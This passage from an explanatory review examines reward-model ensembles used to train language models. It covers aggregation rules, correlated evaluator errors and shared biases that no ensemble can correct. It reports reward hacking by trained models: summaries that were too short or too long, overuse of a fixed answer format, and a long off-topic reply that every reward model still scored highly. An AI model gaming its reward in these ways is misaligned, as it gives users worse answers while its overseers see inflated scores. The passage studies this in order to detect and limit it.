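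*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score, did worse than the mean, the median and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. Because each reward model's zero is arbitrary, the researchers also added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. This makes the lowest score meaningful, but it leaves many scores negative, so developers cannot multiply them directly.

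### Flaws that every evaluator shares

An ensemble only helps if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored 16 responses, they ranked different ones first more than half the time. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members came from the same run, and both worked better than single reward models.

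Some reward hacking remained even in the more varied ensembles. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused a fixed answer format. In one example, every reward model gave a positive score to a long reply that did not address the user's message.

No aggregation rule in general use can correct a mistake that every evaluator shares. Suppose two responses deserve 0.6 and 0.5 from every evaluator, but each evaluator adds 0.2 to the second because it is longer. The second then scores 0.7 from all of them and wins under the sum, the product and the max-min rule, whatever the weights. Pareto optimality requires this result, because every evaluator scores the second response higher.

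*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone cannot distinguish an error shared by all evaluators from a real difference in quality. For example, evaluators that all overrate long answers by 0.2 give the same scores that accurate evaluators would give if long answers really were 0.2 better. Disagreement between evaluators measures only the errors they don't share, so unanimous scores can still be wrong.

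Partly shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more evaluators. If the errors of J evaluators have equal variance and an average correlation of c, their mean is as reliable as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)c)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, five evaluators are worth 1.67 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. Searching through more responses makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the mean overrates the chosen response grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is 41% higher for 256 candidates than for 16, apart from any constant bias.

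Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for KL-penalised training. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, a larger ensemble brings the trained model closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If the errors share a bias, the trained model approaches the optimal model for the biased reward instead. The resulting distortion grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. Under the formula for the optimal model, overrating a response by 0.3 multiplies its probability relative to other responses by about 20 when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and by about 400 when β is 0.05.

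Even evaluators of different qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, can share a flaw, because developers often use the same judge model for every criterion, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did in training. Before the model was trained on the weighted sum, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted its answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where an outside judge rejected them. After training, the share was nearly half.

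Detecting a shared flaw therefore requires evidence from outside the evaluators. A single outside judge may not be enough, because Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in its scores look exactly like an error shared by all the evaluators. They recommend two outside measures that work in different ways, such as software that checks the answer and a judge model not used in training.
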